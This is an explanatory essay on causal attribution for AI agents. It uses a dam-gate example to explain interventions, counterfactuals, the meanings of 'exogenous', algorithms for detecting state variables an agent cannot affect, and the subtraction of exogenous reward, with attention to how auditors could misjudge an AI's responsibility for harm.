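# Separating what an AI causes from what would have happened anyway

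## What does it mean to say that an AI caused something?

Causal attribution means working out which events happened because of an action and which would have happened without it. Lawyers, doctors and economists have long faced this problem, and it arises for artificial intelligence because an AI system acts in a world that also changes by itself. For example, a trading program may make money only because the whole market rose, and a delivery robot may be passing a wall just as the wall collapses. Engineers need to make this distinction when they train a system on the results of its actions or penalise it for damage, as do auditors and courts when they ask whether a system did harm.

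Much of the method comes from reinforcement learning and econometrics, which developed separately. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, and econometrics is the statistical study of economic data. The mathematical theory of causation gives the two fields a common language, but they use one of its central words in conflicting ways.

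In this example, an AI controls the gate of a dam above a town. Each morning it observes the rain and opens the gate or keeps it closed. Opening the gate releases water from the reservoir but swells the river below, while keeping it closed holds the water back but risks the reservoir filling and spilling over. The table gives the weather, the AI's habits and the chance of a flood that day.

| Rain | Share of days | AI opens the gate | Flood if open | Flood if closed |
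|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 20% | 90% | 30% | 50% |
| Light | 80% | 10% | 2% | 0% |

The numbers are invented and rest on two assumptions: the AI knows only whether the day's rain is heavy or light, and nothing else that makes its choices vary affects flooding. The four flood percentages would therefore be the same if an engineer set the gate by hand.

### The parts of the model

The AI at the dam is an agent, a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. The state is everything about those surroundings that affects what happens next, such as the rain, the water level and whether the town is dry. The actions are opening and closing the gate. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, which here is to open the gate on 90% of heavy-rain days and 10% of light-rain days.

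A Markov decision process (MDP) combines these into a model of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, write its core as $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The reward at the dam might be minus one for every flood and zero otherwise. "Markov" means the model assumes that the present state contains all the information from the past that is relevant to the next step.

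An MDP contains probabilities and no account of how they arise. A structural causal model supplies one: a set of equations showing how each variable is produced by its causes and by a noise term. For one day at the dam it has three equations:

$$R = f_R(U_R), \qquad A = \pi(R, U_A), \qquad F = f_F(R, A, U_F)$$

Here $R$ is the rain, $A$ the gate, $F$ the flood, and $\pi$ the AI's policy. The $U$ terms are noise variables, which stand for whatever the model leaves out, such as the pressure systems behind the rain, the random draw inside the AI's program, and the debris in the river channel. Once the noise variables have values, the equations determine everything else, so all the uncertainty comes from the noise. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) studies which variables an AI system has reason to respond to or influence. Its models leave the decision's equation blank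 until the agent completes the model by selecting a policy.

An intervention, written $do(A=a)$, sets a variable to a value from outside, regardless of its usual causes. To compute the result of $do(A=\text{open})$, we replace the equation for the gate with the value "open" and leave the other equations unchanged. An intervention can also replace a whole policy, as when a town retires the AI and brings back a human operator.

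Seeing the gate open is different from having an engineer force it open, because an open gate is evidence of heavy rain and an engineer's override is not. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) shows how large the difference can be, using a toy stockroom. When the manager leaves an empty stockroom unfilled, the chance that it is full the next day is 10%. When a program imposes the same decision, the chance is 82%. The chances differ because the manager's operating errors influence both the decision and the later stock. A standard MDP can hold only one such set of probabilities, so anyone who fits an MDP to a human operator's records should check which set it is.

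A counterfactual describes what would have happened in the same case if something had been different. Bareinboim and colleagues use two questions about driving to distinguish counterfactuals from interventions. "If I brake hard, will my vehicle avoid an accident?" is about an intervention, while "Was it the hard brake that prevented the accident?" is about a counterfactual.

Both kinds of question need a baseline, a state or course of events to compare with the actual one. The baseline assumes some default action, or inaction, in place of the agent's own. At the dam, a closed gate is an obvious default, but so is a half-open gate, or whatever the last human operator used to do. The world would keep changing under any of these baselines. With the gate closed all year, the reservoir would still rise and fall, even though the AI can affect the reservoir. All changes that would occur without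 the agent's action are called background dynamics.

### Three questions

Someone who asks whether the AI causes floods may be asking whether the gate can affect flooding at all, how much it changes flooding on average, or whether opening it caused last Tuesday's flood.

Courts already treat some causal questions separately. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) builds its account of causal questions on a case in which more than three thousand women in the United States sued Pfizer, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The plaintiffs had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it had caused theirs. The court found no proof that the drug can cause diabetes at doses of 10, 20 or 40 mg and left the matter open at 80 mg. It also held that the two women chosen as test cases had not shown that the drug caused their illness.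 Dawid and Musio add the question a patient faces before taking the drug, which is how much it would change her risk.

To identify **possible influence**, we only need to know the causal structure, meaning which variables directly affect which. If we draw the dam's three equations as arrows from cause to effect, the arrows run from rain to gate, from rain to flood and from gate to flood. No chain of arrows leads from the gate back to the rain, so the chance of rain is the same under every policy the AI might adopt. Everitt and colleagues state that the same holds for any variable that isn't downstream of the decision. In their example, a system that recommends posts can't influence the opinions a user held beforehand, but it can influence the opinions the user holds after reading the posts. An arrow from gate to flood allows for an effect but doesn't guarantee one or show how large it would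 be.

The average effect requires an estimate of what an intervention does. For the dam it is the difference

$$P(F=1 \mid do(A=\text{open})) - P(F=1 \mid do(A=\text{closed})),$$

where $F=1$ means that the town floods. The best evidence is an experiment that sets the gate at random. Without one, the analyst has to deal with confounders, common causes of the action and the outcome that make the two move together, as rain does here. Dawid and Musio argue that counterfactuals are unnecessary at this stage, and the argument is persuasive: a decision-maker needs two forecasts, one for each action, and each forecast concerns something that could really be done and observed. An average can also mislead about possible influence. If an action prevents as many floods as it brings, its average effect is zero although it matters a great deal on particular days.

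The single case is harder, and Dawid and Musio explain why with a plaintiff they call Juanita, who took 80 mg of Lipitor daily for three years and developed diabetes. Both events are known, but it is uncertain whether the drug caused the diabetes, and data on other patients bear on that question only indirectly. The usual legal test is whether the illness would not have developed "but for" the drug, which requires a counterfactual about one person.

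An analyst can use a structural causal model to answer such a question in three steps. The analyst first infers the likely values of the noise variables from what actually happened, then replaces the action with the default action, and finally works through the equations again with the inferred noise. The noise stays the same because the debris in the channel last Tuesday would have been there whatever the gate did.

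Many causal models fit the same probabilities. In one model of the dam, any debris that floods the town on a heavy-rain day with the gate open would also flood it with the gate closed. In another, the floods with the gate open and the floods with it closed are caused by unrelated mishaps. Both models can reproduce every number in the table, but they give different answers about what would have happened last Tuesday with the gate in the other position. More records of the same kind would not show which model is right, because no record can show the same day with the gate both open and closed.

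Lally and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy three-state Markov decision process in which one step has an ordinary probability of 60%. Given an observed transition from another state, the counterfactual probability of that step could be anything from 0 to 100%, depending on which of the compatible causal models one assumed. A popular choice, the Gumbel-max model, gave 65%. Two further assumptions about what makes a counterfactual plausible narrowed the range to exactly 60%, with no change in the data. An auditor who reports a single probability that an AI caused a particular harm (usually the probability of necessity) should therefore state the assumptions behind it.

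A causal claim also depends on the alternative chosen for comparison. Did Juanita become ill because she took 80 mg instead of 40 mg, or because she took it for three years instead of two? Dawid and Musio find the same problem in the lawsuits that American states brought against tobacco companies for the cost of treating smokers. If the companies had published what they knew about the dangers, people would have given up smoking and lived longer, and their care might have cost more in total. The claim for damages makes sense only when compared with an imagined world in which people were healthier but lived no longer. Dawid and Musio conclude that choosing what to hold fixed is more a matter of imagination than science. That is a little overstated for a dam, where an engineer can often say which alternatives were available that morning. But someone still has to choose the alternative, because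 comparing what happened with keeping the gate closed may give the opposite answer to comparing it with opening the gate a day earlier, even for the same flood.

The answer to one of these questions therefore doesn't settle the others. *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* (2026) warns that causal effects and causal attribution can lead to contrasting conclusions. In a medical example from *Probability of Root Cause* (2026), diet may be a cause of high blood pressure in a population, but some people would have high blood pressure, or not have it, whatever they ate, so diet is not the cause for them. Similarly, a dam policy that prevents more floods than it causes may still have caused this one.

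*Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) argues that claims about what caused a past event are worth assessing, even informally, because the answer is indirect evidence about what a future policy would achieve. This is a reason for policymakers to consider more than average effects, even though nobody can change the past. The paper's example is the claim that social media caused the decline in teenagers' mental health. Randomised trials measure what an intervention does, while this claim is about the cause of something that has already happened. The paper's author knows of no formal method for attributing a demographic trend to a cause. With an AI, there is also a more direct reason to ask what caused a particular event, because compensation and blame depend on the answer.

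### Three meanings of "exogenous"

All the fields involved use "exogenous" to describe what comes from outside, but they disagree about what it is outside of.

In reinforcement learning, "exogenous" means outside the agent's influence. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) starts from the observation that in many practical systems the agent's actions directly influence only some of the state variables. The rain is exogenous in this sense. Indirect influence also counts, however. The gate does not touch the fields below the town, but it changes the river and the river changes the fields, so the fields are within the agent's influence. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022) uses a stricter definition, in which exogenous factors must also have no influence on the reward. Rain would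 fail that requirement because it brings floods, while a flickering street lamp in the picture from the dam's camera would meet it.

In a structural causal model, "exogenous" means outside the model, and the exogenous variables are the noise terms. Rain is endogenous in the model of the dam because it has its own equation, although it is exogenous in reinforcement learning. Which variables are exogenous also depends on the modeller. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a patient's DNA, which is a background factor for a physician who cannot see it and usable information for one who can.

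In econometrics, whether a variable is exogenous depends on its place in an equation. A regression explains one variable by others, plus a disturbance term for everything omitted. Pollock's *Weak Exogeneity* calls an explanatory variable exogenous if it arises outside the equation and is uncorrelated with the disturbance. *Exogeneity Revisited* (Pearl, 2010) translates this condition into causal notation as $P(y \mid do(x)) = P(y \mid x)$, which means that what one sees among cases with $X=x$ is what one would get by setting $X$ to $x$. The gate fails this condition in an equation that explains floods by the gate alone, because the rain is then part of the disturbance and the AI responds to rain. If the equation includes rain, the gate meets the condition, even though it is the AI's own action. Wind can fail the condition even though no gate can change it, because an equation that explains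 floods by wind alone leaves out the rain that arrives in the same storms.

Pollock describes a market in which farmers decide how much to grow based on last year's price. Their supply is "predetermined" because it is uncorrelated with this year's or any later shock to demand, but it is not "strictly exogenous" because past shocks affected it. Likewise, if an AI adjusts its policy after each flood, that policy is predetermined but not strictly exogenous.

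The econometricians Engle, Hendry and Richard complained in *Exogeneity* that the term "exogeneity" had no unambiguous definition, and that this had confused its connection with causality. In the version published in 1983, they called a variable exogenous "for a given purpose" if an analyst can take its values as given without losing relevant information. Pearl objects that their approach relies on probabilities alone, and that probabilities cannot carry causal information.

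From here on, "exogenous state variable" means a part of the state whose future the agent's actions cannot change, whether or not it affects the reward. "Endogenous state variable" means a part that the agent's actions can change, directly or through other variables. "Noise variables" are the unmodelled inputs to a structural causal model. "Econometric exogeneity" is the property studied in econometrics, which a variable has only in relation to a particular equation.

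## Which parts of the world can an agent not affect?

An AI that adjusts the settings of a mobile phone company's masts cannot change where the customers are or how radio waves travel. Trimponias and Dietterich start from this example in *Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards* (2023, revised January 2026). They work out how to separate exogenous state variables, which the agent cannot affect, from endogenous ones, first in theory and then from data. They aim to make the agent learn faster, and do so by removing the part of the reward that it cannot influence. An auditor can use the same theory to ask what an AI could have affected, but needs more from it than a learner does.

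Many other papers assume the separation rather than look for it. Maran and colleagues build it into their model, as does *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026), which deals with problems such as stock control. There the state consists of the stock on hand and an outside input, such as demand, arrivals or prices, that evolves regardless of the agent's orders. This assumption is reasonable for the prices a corner shop pays but false for a buyer large enough to affect market prices, and an analyst who makes it can't discover the error from the fitted model.

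### The causal definition

Let $X$ be a set of state variables, $X_t$ their values at time $t$, and $H$ the last time step. Trimponias and Dietterich call $X$ causally exogenous if, for every time $t$ and every action $a$,

$$P(X_{t+1},\ldots,X_H \mid X_t, do(A_t=a)) = P(X_{t+1},\ldots,X_H \mid X_t).$$

The equation means that once we know the present value of $X$, imposing an action does not change the probabilities of anything $X$ does later. It covers the whole future because some effects take time. For example, opening the dam's gate this morning does not affect the fields downstream until the water reaches them.

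A causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects, gives an equivalent criterion when it covers every time step. A variable is causally exogenous exactly when no chain of arrows leads from any action to any later value of that variable. Trimponias and Dietterich prove both directions. If there is no such chain, any other route from the action to the variable must pass through a common effect, where two arrows meet head to head. Knowing one cause of a common effect gives no information about the other until we observe the effect, so the route carries no information. Conversely, if a chain does exist, we can always choose probabilities for its arrows that make the action affect the variable.

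A chain of arrows therefore disqualifies a variable even if the effect along it is tiny, or if two effects cancel out. Under this definition, a set is causally exogenous if and only if each of its members is, so any part of an exogenous set is also exogenous.

### The probabilistic definition

Usually nobody has the causal graph. What an agent's records do provide is an estimate of how the next state depends on the present state and the action. Trimponias and Dietterich therefore add a weaker definition that needs only these probabilities. Divide the state into $E$ and $X$, and write $E'$ and $X'$ for their values one step later. The division is valid if

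$$P(E',X' \mid E,X,A) = P(E' \mid E,X,A,X')\,P(X' \mid X).$$

The last factor means that the next $X$ depends only on the present $X$. The other factor lets the next $E$ depend on everything, including the new value of $X$. At the dam, rain can influence the river, the floods and the AI's choice, but neither the gate nor the river can help predict the rain.

There can be several valid divisions, but only one has the largest exogenous set $X$. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ each belong to a valid division. No arrow enters either set from the action or from any variable outside that set, so no arrow enters their union from outside it, and the union is also valid. Merging all the valid sets therefore gives the largest one, which contains all the others.

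A subset of a valid exogenous set may not be valid itself. Trimponias and Dietterich show this with a graph of three variables. In the dam example, let $S_2$ be rain in the hills, $S_1$ the flow of a wild stream that the rain feeds, and $S_3$ the river below the gate. Rain alone is a valid exogenous set, and so are rain and stream together, but the stream alone is not. If rain is in $E$, the stream's next value depends on something outside $X$, so the equation no longer holds. The stream alone does qualify under the causal definition, because no setting of the gate can change it.

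The merging argument also has a limit that matters for attribution, because it takes both divisions from the same graph. Suppose a storm each day drives debris against the left or right bank with equal chance, the gate steers the current left or right, and a field floods when current and debris are on the same side. The field floods on half of all days whichever way the gate points, so the field alone satisfies the probabilistic definition, as does the debris alone. The two together do not, because anyone who knows where the debris lodged and whether the field flooded can work out the gate's position. An auditor who tested only the field would call it exogenous, even though the gate's position determined each day whether it flooded. The graph criterion gives the right answer here because an arrow runs from the gate to the field.

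### Finding the division from data

Trimponias and Dietterich turn the probabilistic definition into a test. The agent first explores and records each state, action and next state, typically 3,000 times in their smaller experiments. For a candidate set $X$, with $E$ as the remainder, the test is whether

$$I(X';[E,A]\mid X)=0.$$

$I$ is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much $E$ and the action together reduce uncertainty about the next $X$ once the present $X$ is known. It is zero exactly when they add no information. The goal is then to find the largest set $X$ for which $I$ is zero. Econometricians use a closely related test, called Granger causality.

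Two practical obstacles stand in the way. Sensors often record mixtures, so that a single reading contains some of what the agent controls and some of what it doesn't. The algorithms therefore look for weighted sums of the readings, using a matrix $W$ whose columns are perpendicular directions in the space of states. "Dimension" below means one such direction. The other obstacle is that conditional mutual information is hard to estimate, so Trimponias and Dietterich replace it with a quantity based on correlations, the conditional correlation coefficient (CCC). For variables $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ with covariance matrices $\Sigma$, they compute

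$$V=\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}\left(\Sigma_{XY}-\Sigma_{XZ}\Sigma_{ZZ}^{-1}\Sigma_{ZY}\right)\Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2}$$

and add up the squares of its entries. The bracket is the covariance between $X$ and $Y$ that remains after subtracting what $Z$ predicts linearly, and the outer factors put it on a common scale. If the variables follow a joint normal distribution, the CCC is zero exactly when $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$. With real data it is never exactly zero, so the algorithms accept anything below a threshold, normally 0.05.

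The Global Rank Descending Scheme (GRDS) first tests whether all $d$ dimensions of the state are exogenous. It searches for the $d$ directions with the lowest CCC and stops if that value is below the threshold. Otherwise, it tries again with $d-1$ directions, then $d-2$, and so on. The first success is the largest exogenous set. A binary search over the number of directions would be quicker, but it could give the wrong answer because, as with the stream, a smaller set may fail where a larger one passes. Trimponias and Dietterich prove that GRDS finds the unique largest exogenous set if the probabilities are exact and the optimisation is perfect.

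The Stepwise Rank Ascending Scheme (SRAS) works upwards from an empty set, adding one direction at a time. It picks each direction with a simpler test, which leaves out $E$ and checks only whether the action helps to predict the next $X$. It then applies the full test to all the directions collected so far. If they fail, SRAS keeps the new direction on a provisional list, because a later addition may make the set pass, as adding the rain does for the stream. Each search is small, but SRAS can miss part of the maximum even under ideal conditions. A hybrid, Simplified-GRDS, works downwards like GRDS, searching with the simpler test and confirming the result with the full one.

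### What the algorithms recovered

Trimponias and Dietterich tested the three algorithms on artificial environments whose equations they wrote. The table gives the average number of exogenous dimensions each algorithm returned. The "expected" column is the size of the state minus the number of action variables, for a reason explained below.

| Environment | Exogenous / endogenous by design | Action variables | Expected | GRDS | Simplified-GRDS | SRAS |
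|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 dimensions, linear | 25 / 25 | 1 | 49 | 48.5 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| 10 dimensions, nonlinear, threshold 0.05 | 5 / 5 | 1 | 9 | 7.7 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| The same, threshold 0.1 | 5 / 5 | 1 | 9 | 7.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 10 dimensions, every action moves every endogenous variable | 5 / 5 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| 20 dimensions, likewise | 10 / 10 | 10 | 10 | 15.6 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
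| 35 dimensions, sparse | 15 / 20 | 10 | 25 | 23.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| 70 dimensions, sparse | 30 / 40 | 20 | 50 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.0 |

The 50-dimensional environment was built with 25 exogenous dimensions, so the result of 49 was a surprise. The paper's explanation is that one action variable pushes the state in only one direction, leaving the 49 perpendicular directions unaffected. By the same reasoning, 20 separate actions in the 70-dimensional environment leave 50 directions unaffected, and two of the three algorithms found exactly 50 in every run. In the 35-dimensional environment, GRDS came close to the expected 25, while the other two algorithms found about six.

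In the nonlinear environment, the number of exogenous dimensions detected depended heavily on the threshold. At 0.05, Simplified-GRDS and SRAS returned between three and four on average, with wide variation from run to run. At 0.1, with the environment unchanged, both returned nine every time.

These numbers are good evidence that the method helps a learner, but weaker evidence that it correctly identifies what an agent can affect, because Trimponias and Dietterich judged the recovered dimensions mainly by how well the agent then learned. Even in the 35-dimensional failures, the algorithms that found six dimensions still led to very good learning. Finding the correct number of dimensions also doesn't guarantee finding the correct directions. In two other nonlinear environments, GRDS reported exactly nine dimensions, as expected, but learning then failed badly.

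The most worrying rows for an auditor are those where the algorithms reported too many dimensions as unaffected by the actions. Five independent actions can push the state in five directions, so at most five of ten dimensions can be free of their influence, yet all three algorithms reported more than seven. In the 20-dimensional case they reported about 16, where at most ten are possible. The paper describes these results as the expected size, but its own argument about directions implies otherwise. The algorithms probably overcounted because the actions in these environments all push the endogenous variables in much the same way, so most of their effect lies along one direction and the rest is weak enough to fall below the threshold.

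The successful 70-dimensional result needs the same scrutiny. In that environment, 40 variables are endogenous by design, and the agent controls 20 of them only through other variables. None of the 40 is exogenous by the graph criterion. A combination of them could be exogenous if the agent's effects on the combined variables cancelled at every later step, but matching the expected count doesn't show that they do. Trimponias and Dietterich write that indirect effects do not arise in their linear environments, which is hard to reconcile with their description of this one. An exact test would detect indirect effects, because the next $X$ would depend on $E$, but a test with a tolerance can miss weak ones.

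In a small road network, an agent drives between nine junctions while traffic, fog, snow and pedestrian numbers vary independently of it. The state has nine indicators for the agent's position and four variables for these outside conditions. Simplified-GRDS classified 11 of the 13 dimensions as exogenous. The extra seven are combinations of position indicators that depend on the agent's action weakly or not at all. Treating them as exogenous does not harm a learner, but an accident inquiry that did the same would place most of the description of where the car was beyond the driver's influence.

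### Learning what the agent controls

Another family of methods approaches the problem from the opposite side and learns what the agent does control. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, imagine a robot with a camera walking beside a pond. Its position matters to the task, while the ducks, the ripples and the changing light do not. They formalise this as an Exogenous Block MDP, in which the hidden state has an endogenous part $s$ and an exogenous part $\xi$ that evolve separately:

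$$T(s',\xi' \mid s,\xi,a)=T(s'\mid s,a)\,T_\xi(\xi'\mid\xi).$$

"Block" refers to the further assumption that each image could have come from only one hidden state, so the image is in principle enough to identify the state.

This model is stricter than the one Trimponias and Dietterich use, because it does not allow $\xi$ to influence $s$. The ducks meet this condition because they never get in the robot's way. Rain at the dam does not count as exogenous here, since it raises the river that the gate controls.

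An inverse model predicts which action produced a given result. The simplest version compares two successive images and predicts the action taken between them. Ducks in the images don't help predict which way a robot stepped, so training doesn't push the model to represent them. The model can also lose information about things the agent controls, such as its position. In a long corridor, the change between two images may be enough to tell a step left from a step right, so the model can give two distant parts of the corridor the same description.

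The algorithm of Efroni and colleagues, Predictive Path Elimination (PPE), avoids this by predicting whole sequences of actions. At each time step, it extends every sequence it has kept by each possible action. The robot repeatedly runs one of these longer sequences, chosen at random, and records the final image. A classifier then learns to predict from the image which sequence the robot ran. If it gives two sequences nearly equal probability across the images, they must have ended in the same controllable state, and PPE discards one of them. This leaves one route to each state. The number of trials needed grows with the number of endogenous states, not the number of arrangements of ducks, but the guarantee holds only if the robot's movements are nearly deterministic.

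*Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) removed the need to restart the robot from a fixed position for each trial. Its algorithm, AC-State, takes two images several steps apart and predicts the first action taken between them. It also limits how many distinct descriptions the model may use, so that the model keeps the smallest set that still predicts the action. In experiments, AC-State almost exactly recovered the true state of a robot arm in front of changing lights and backgrounds, and of an agent in a maze with other agents. The theory requires deterministic movement, a known limit on the number of steps between any two states, and data from a policy that ignores the exogenous part of the world.

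*Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) reports later counterexamples showing that even these conditions are not always enough. AC-State can fail when two states are too far apart in a particular sense, and it fails for every finite number of steps when the endogenous state moves in a cycle. Adding a model that predicts the next state restores the guarantee.

Inverse models also identify something slightly different from what an auditor needs. Lamb and colleagues count a variable as endogenous if the agent can control it or if it affects the agent's control, such as an obstacle in the path of a robot arm. An immovable wall would therefore appear in the learned state even though the robot could not move it. *Reward-Relevance-Filtered Linear Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, 2024) uses "exogenous" in almost the opposite way, for variables that the agent may affect but that have no bearing on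 its reward. Its example is the ripples that spread from a boat. Filtering out the ripples makes sense for steering, but if the boat's wake erodes the riverbank, the filter removes the evidence of the damage. Anyone who reuses a published list of exogenous variables should first check which definition it is based on.

Many recordings contain only video, with no record of the agent's actions. A latent action model tries to infer a short code for what the agent did between two frames, and developers use these codes to train robots from ordinary footage. One network produces the code from both frames, and another reconstructs the later frame from the earlier one and the code. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) explains that when something in the background changes, the second network can get that information only through the code, so the best reconstruction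 requires including the background in the code. The paper proves that, for linear models, no best-fitting code can be free of background noise when that noise varies in every direction.

They also showed the leak in a published model called LAPA, using videos of a robot arm and matching videos in which software had replaced the arm with a different robot making the same movements. They computed the code from an original first frame and an altered second frame, then had the model reconstruct the second frame from the code and the original first frame. A code that held only the action would have produced the original robot in its new position, but the model produced something close to the altered frame. Compared with normal reconstruction, accuracy fell by 7.3 decibels measured against the unaltered second frame, and by only 1.9 decibels against the altered one.

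Several remedies helped in experiments by Lee and colleagues. One is to replace raw pixels with image features that respond less to the background. Another is to train the code on the same movement in different surroundings, so that it keeps only what they share. A third is to make the code predict known actions or the motion of points across the picture. The last two, at least, supply extra information about which changes belong to the agent. An investigator who has footage of an accident but no log of the AI's commands should therefore not expect a standard latent action model to separate what the AI did from the background.

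### How an affected variable can look exogenous

Trimponias and Dietterich say that a probabilistically valid division is sufficient for faster learning, even if it does not match the true causal model. They are right about learning, where a mistake usually leads to a somewhat worse policy. But an auditor who makes the same mistake clears an AI of harm that it could have caused.

This mistake is easy to make with records from a deployed system. Suppose the AI at the dam follows a fixed rule of opening the gate whenever the reservoir passes a certain mark. If $X$ includes the rain and the water levels, it determines the action, so the action adds no information once we know $X$, and the test returns zero. The test then classifies everything as exogenous, including the reservoir level that the gate controls. The data contain no day on which the AI did something else at the same water level,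 so the gate's effect looks like part of the reservoir's natural behaviour.

This is why the proof that the test works requires the agent to try every action in every state. For finite models, Trimponias and Dietterich assume a policy that gives every action some chance in every state, and an environment in which such a policy visits every state repeatedly. No safety-critical system will meet that condition in service. An auditor can sometimes come close to it in a simulator, if the simulator models the relevant effects accurately.

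Random exploration may also miss some of an agent's effects. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* points out that an action may have a large effect on a variable in just one state, which the agent can reach only by deliberate planning. Testing all the variables first and exploring afterwards therefore doesn't work. For example, the controls of a dam's emergency spillway may have no visible effect until the reservoir is almost full.

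A different problem is that a test can miss slow effects. In one example from Trimponias and Dietterich, the action changes $S_1$, and $S_1$ later changes $S_3$. A test that only checks whether the action helps to predict the next value of $S_3$ would miss the agent's effect on it. The full test can detect the connection because it includes $S_1$ in $E$, but it can also fail if nobody measured $S_1$. For example, water from the gate might seep into the ground and reach a cellar weeks later. Without groundwater readings, no one-day test would connect the gate to the water in the cellar.

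The remedy is to compare each action with the variable's values at every later time. Under the standard assumption that causal effects do not cancel exactly, $X$ is causally exogenous if the agent acts at random and $I(X_\tau;A_t\mid X_t)=0$ for every action time $t$ and every later time $\tau$. This takes far more data, and Trimponias and Dietterich suggest checking only a few steps ahead in practice. An auditor would have to choose the number of steps from knowledge of the physical process, since a check that covers a week will miss seepage that takes a month.

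The random actions matter here because an AI's ordinary choices can produce the reverse error. If the AI opens the gate when it rains in the hills, and the same weather reaches the town a day later, then rain in the town will tend to follow the gate's opening. A test that doesn't account for rain in the hills may make it look as if the gate affects the weather.

Choosing the threshold also takes judgement, and Trimponias and Dietterich say they have no theoretical guidance for it. They advise starting at about 0.1 and lowering it until either the exogenous set or the agent's performance stops changing. An auditor can't use performance as a guide, and should report the result at several thresholds so readers can see whether it holds. Even a strict threshold will miss some effects, because the CCC measures only linear relationships. For example, suppose a valve can turn from −1 to +1 and does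 equal damage in both directions. If the tests turn it both ways equally often, its position won't correlate with the damage.

Another gap is that the definition compares the agent's actions only with one another. If a robot's motor warms the room equally whatever the robot does, the temperature counts as exogenous because none of the robot's actions changes it. Switching the robot off would cool the room, but the analysis includes that effect only if "off" is one of the actions. Auditors should often include it, because they may be asking whether the system should have been deployed at all.

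*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* presents ExoRL, an algorithm that builds up a set of variables it can certify as endogenous and uses them to reach new states where it can test for more. It doesn't try to certify variables as exogenous because, according to the paper, that can require an impractical amount of data when the agent's effect may be too small to detect. The amount of data ExoRL needs grows only with the logarithm of the total number of variables. The world need not be deterministic, but the exogenous variables must not influence the endogenous ones or the reward. An audit can likewise start by looking for variables the AI does affect. If a variable responds when the auditor changes the AI's action at random, the AI can influence it, and further testing will not reverse that finding. If the variable doesn't respond, the auditor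 should report which actions the test included, which states it reached, how long it ran and how small an effect it could have detected.

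## How can an agent's results be separated from luck?

An agent that learns from rewards has to work out which of its actions led to them, which is known as the credit assignment problem. This is hard because a reward may arrive long after the action that produced it, and because much of the reward's variation may come from events the agent didn't influence. At the dam, a wet month brings more floods than a dry one under almost any policy, so an AI that tries a better rule in a wet month may conclude that the rule is worse. Averaging over many months would correct the mistake, but slowly.

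Researchers have found faster ways to separate an agent's results from luck, all of which use information about outside events. The agent can subtract the part of the reward that those events predict, replay the same events under different actions, or judge an action using information that arrives later. Researchers designed these methods for learning, and some errors that don't harm learning would mislead someone auditing the agent.

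### Subtracting the outside part of the reward

Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, start from a state already divided into exogenous variables $x$ and endogenous variables $e$. They write the reward for action $a$ as a sum:

$$R(x,e,a) = R_{exo}(x) + R_{end}(x,e,a).$$

The agent estimates $R_{exo}$ by fitting a regression that predicts the reward from $x$ alone. It then subtracts this estimate from the reward and learns from the remainder. The agent still observes $x$ when choosing an action, because the best gate position depends on the rain.

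This leaves the best policy unchanged, and the proof uses the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the most reward an agent can expect to collect from there on. Let $V(e,x;h)$ be that value with $h$ steps left, let $m_{exo}$ and $m_{end}$ be the average rewards of the two kinds, and let $\gamma$ be a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Then

$$V(e,x;h) = \max_a \{\, m_{exo}(x) + m_{end}(e,x,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(e',x';h-1)] \,\}.$$

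With one step left there is no future term. The action does not appear in $m_{exo}(x)$, so that term can move outside the maximum, and the value is $m_{exo}(x)$ plus the best available $m_{end}$. Now suppose the value also splits into two parts, $V_{exo}(x') + V_{end}(e',x')$, when $h-1$ steps are left. No action can change the probabilities of $x'$, so the expected value of $V_{exo}(x')$ can move outside the maximum too. This gives two separate equations. The first covers the outside reward:

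$$V_{exo}(x;h) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V_{exo}(x';h-1)] + m_{exo}(x)$$

The second covers the remainder, and only here does the agent have anything to choose:

$$V_{end}(e,x;h) = \max_a \{\, \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V_{end}(e',x';h-1)] + m_{end}(e,x,a) \,\}$$

We can extend the split to any number of steps by repeating the argument. The first equation contains no action, so it adds the same amount to every policy's value. A policy that is best for the remainder is therefore best for the whole reward.

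Trimponias and Dietterich say the main limitation of their approach is that it needs an additive reward, since nobody knows how often real rewards are additive. Strictly, every reward has this form, because $R_{end}$ may depend on everything, so what matters in practice is how much of the variation a function of $x$ can remove. At the dam, with the AI behaving as it does now, the town floods on 32% of heavy-rain days and 0.2% of light-rain days. Subtracting those two predictions removes about a quarter of the variance in the daily reward. The rest comes from things the rain doesn't predict, such as debris in the channel.

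An auditor should not treat the subtracted part as bad luck, because the 32% is the flood rate in heavy rain given what the AI usually does. If the AI always kept the gate closed in heavy rain, the regression would predict floods on 50% of those days. An auditor who attributed all of them to the rain would excuse the AI for floods it could have prevented, since opening the gate would have reduced the rate to 30%. This isn't a problem for a learner, which only needs to compare one action with another on the same kind of day.

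### When subtraction helps and when it hurts

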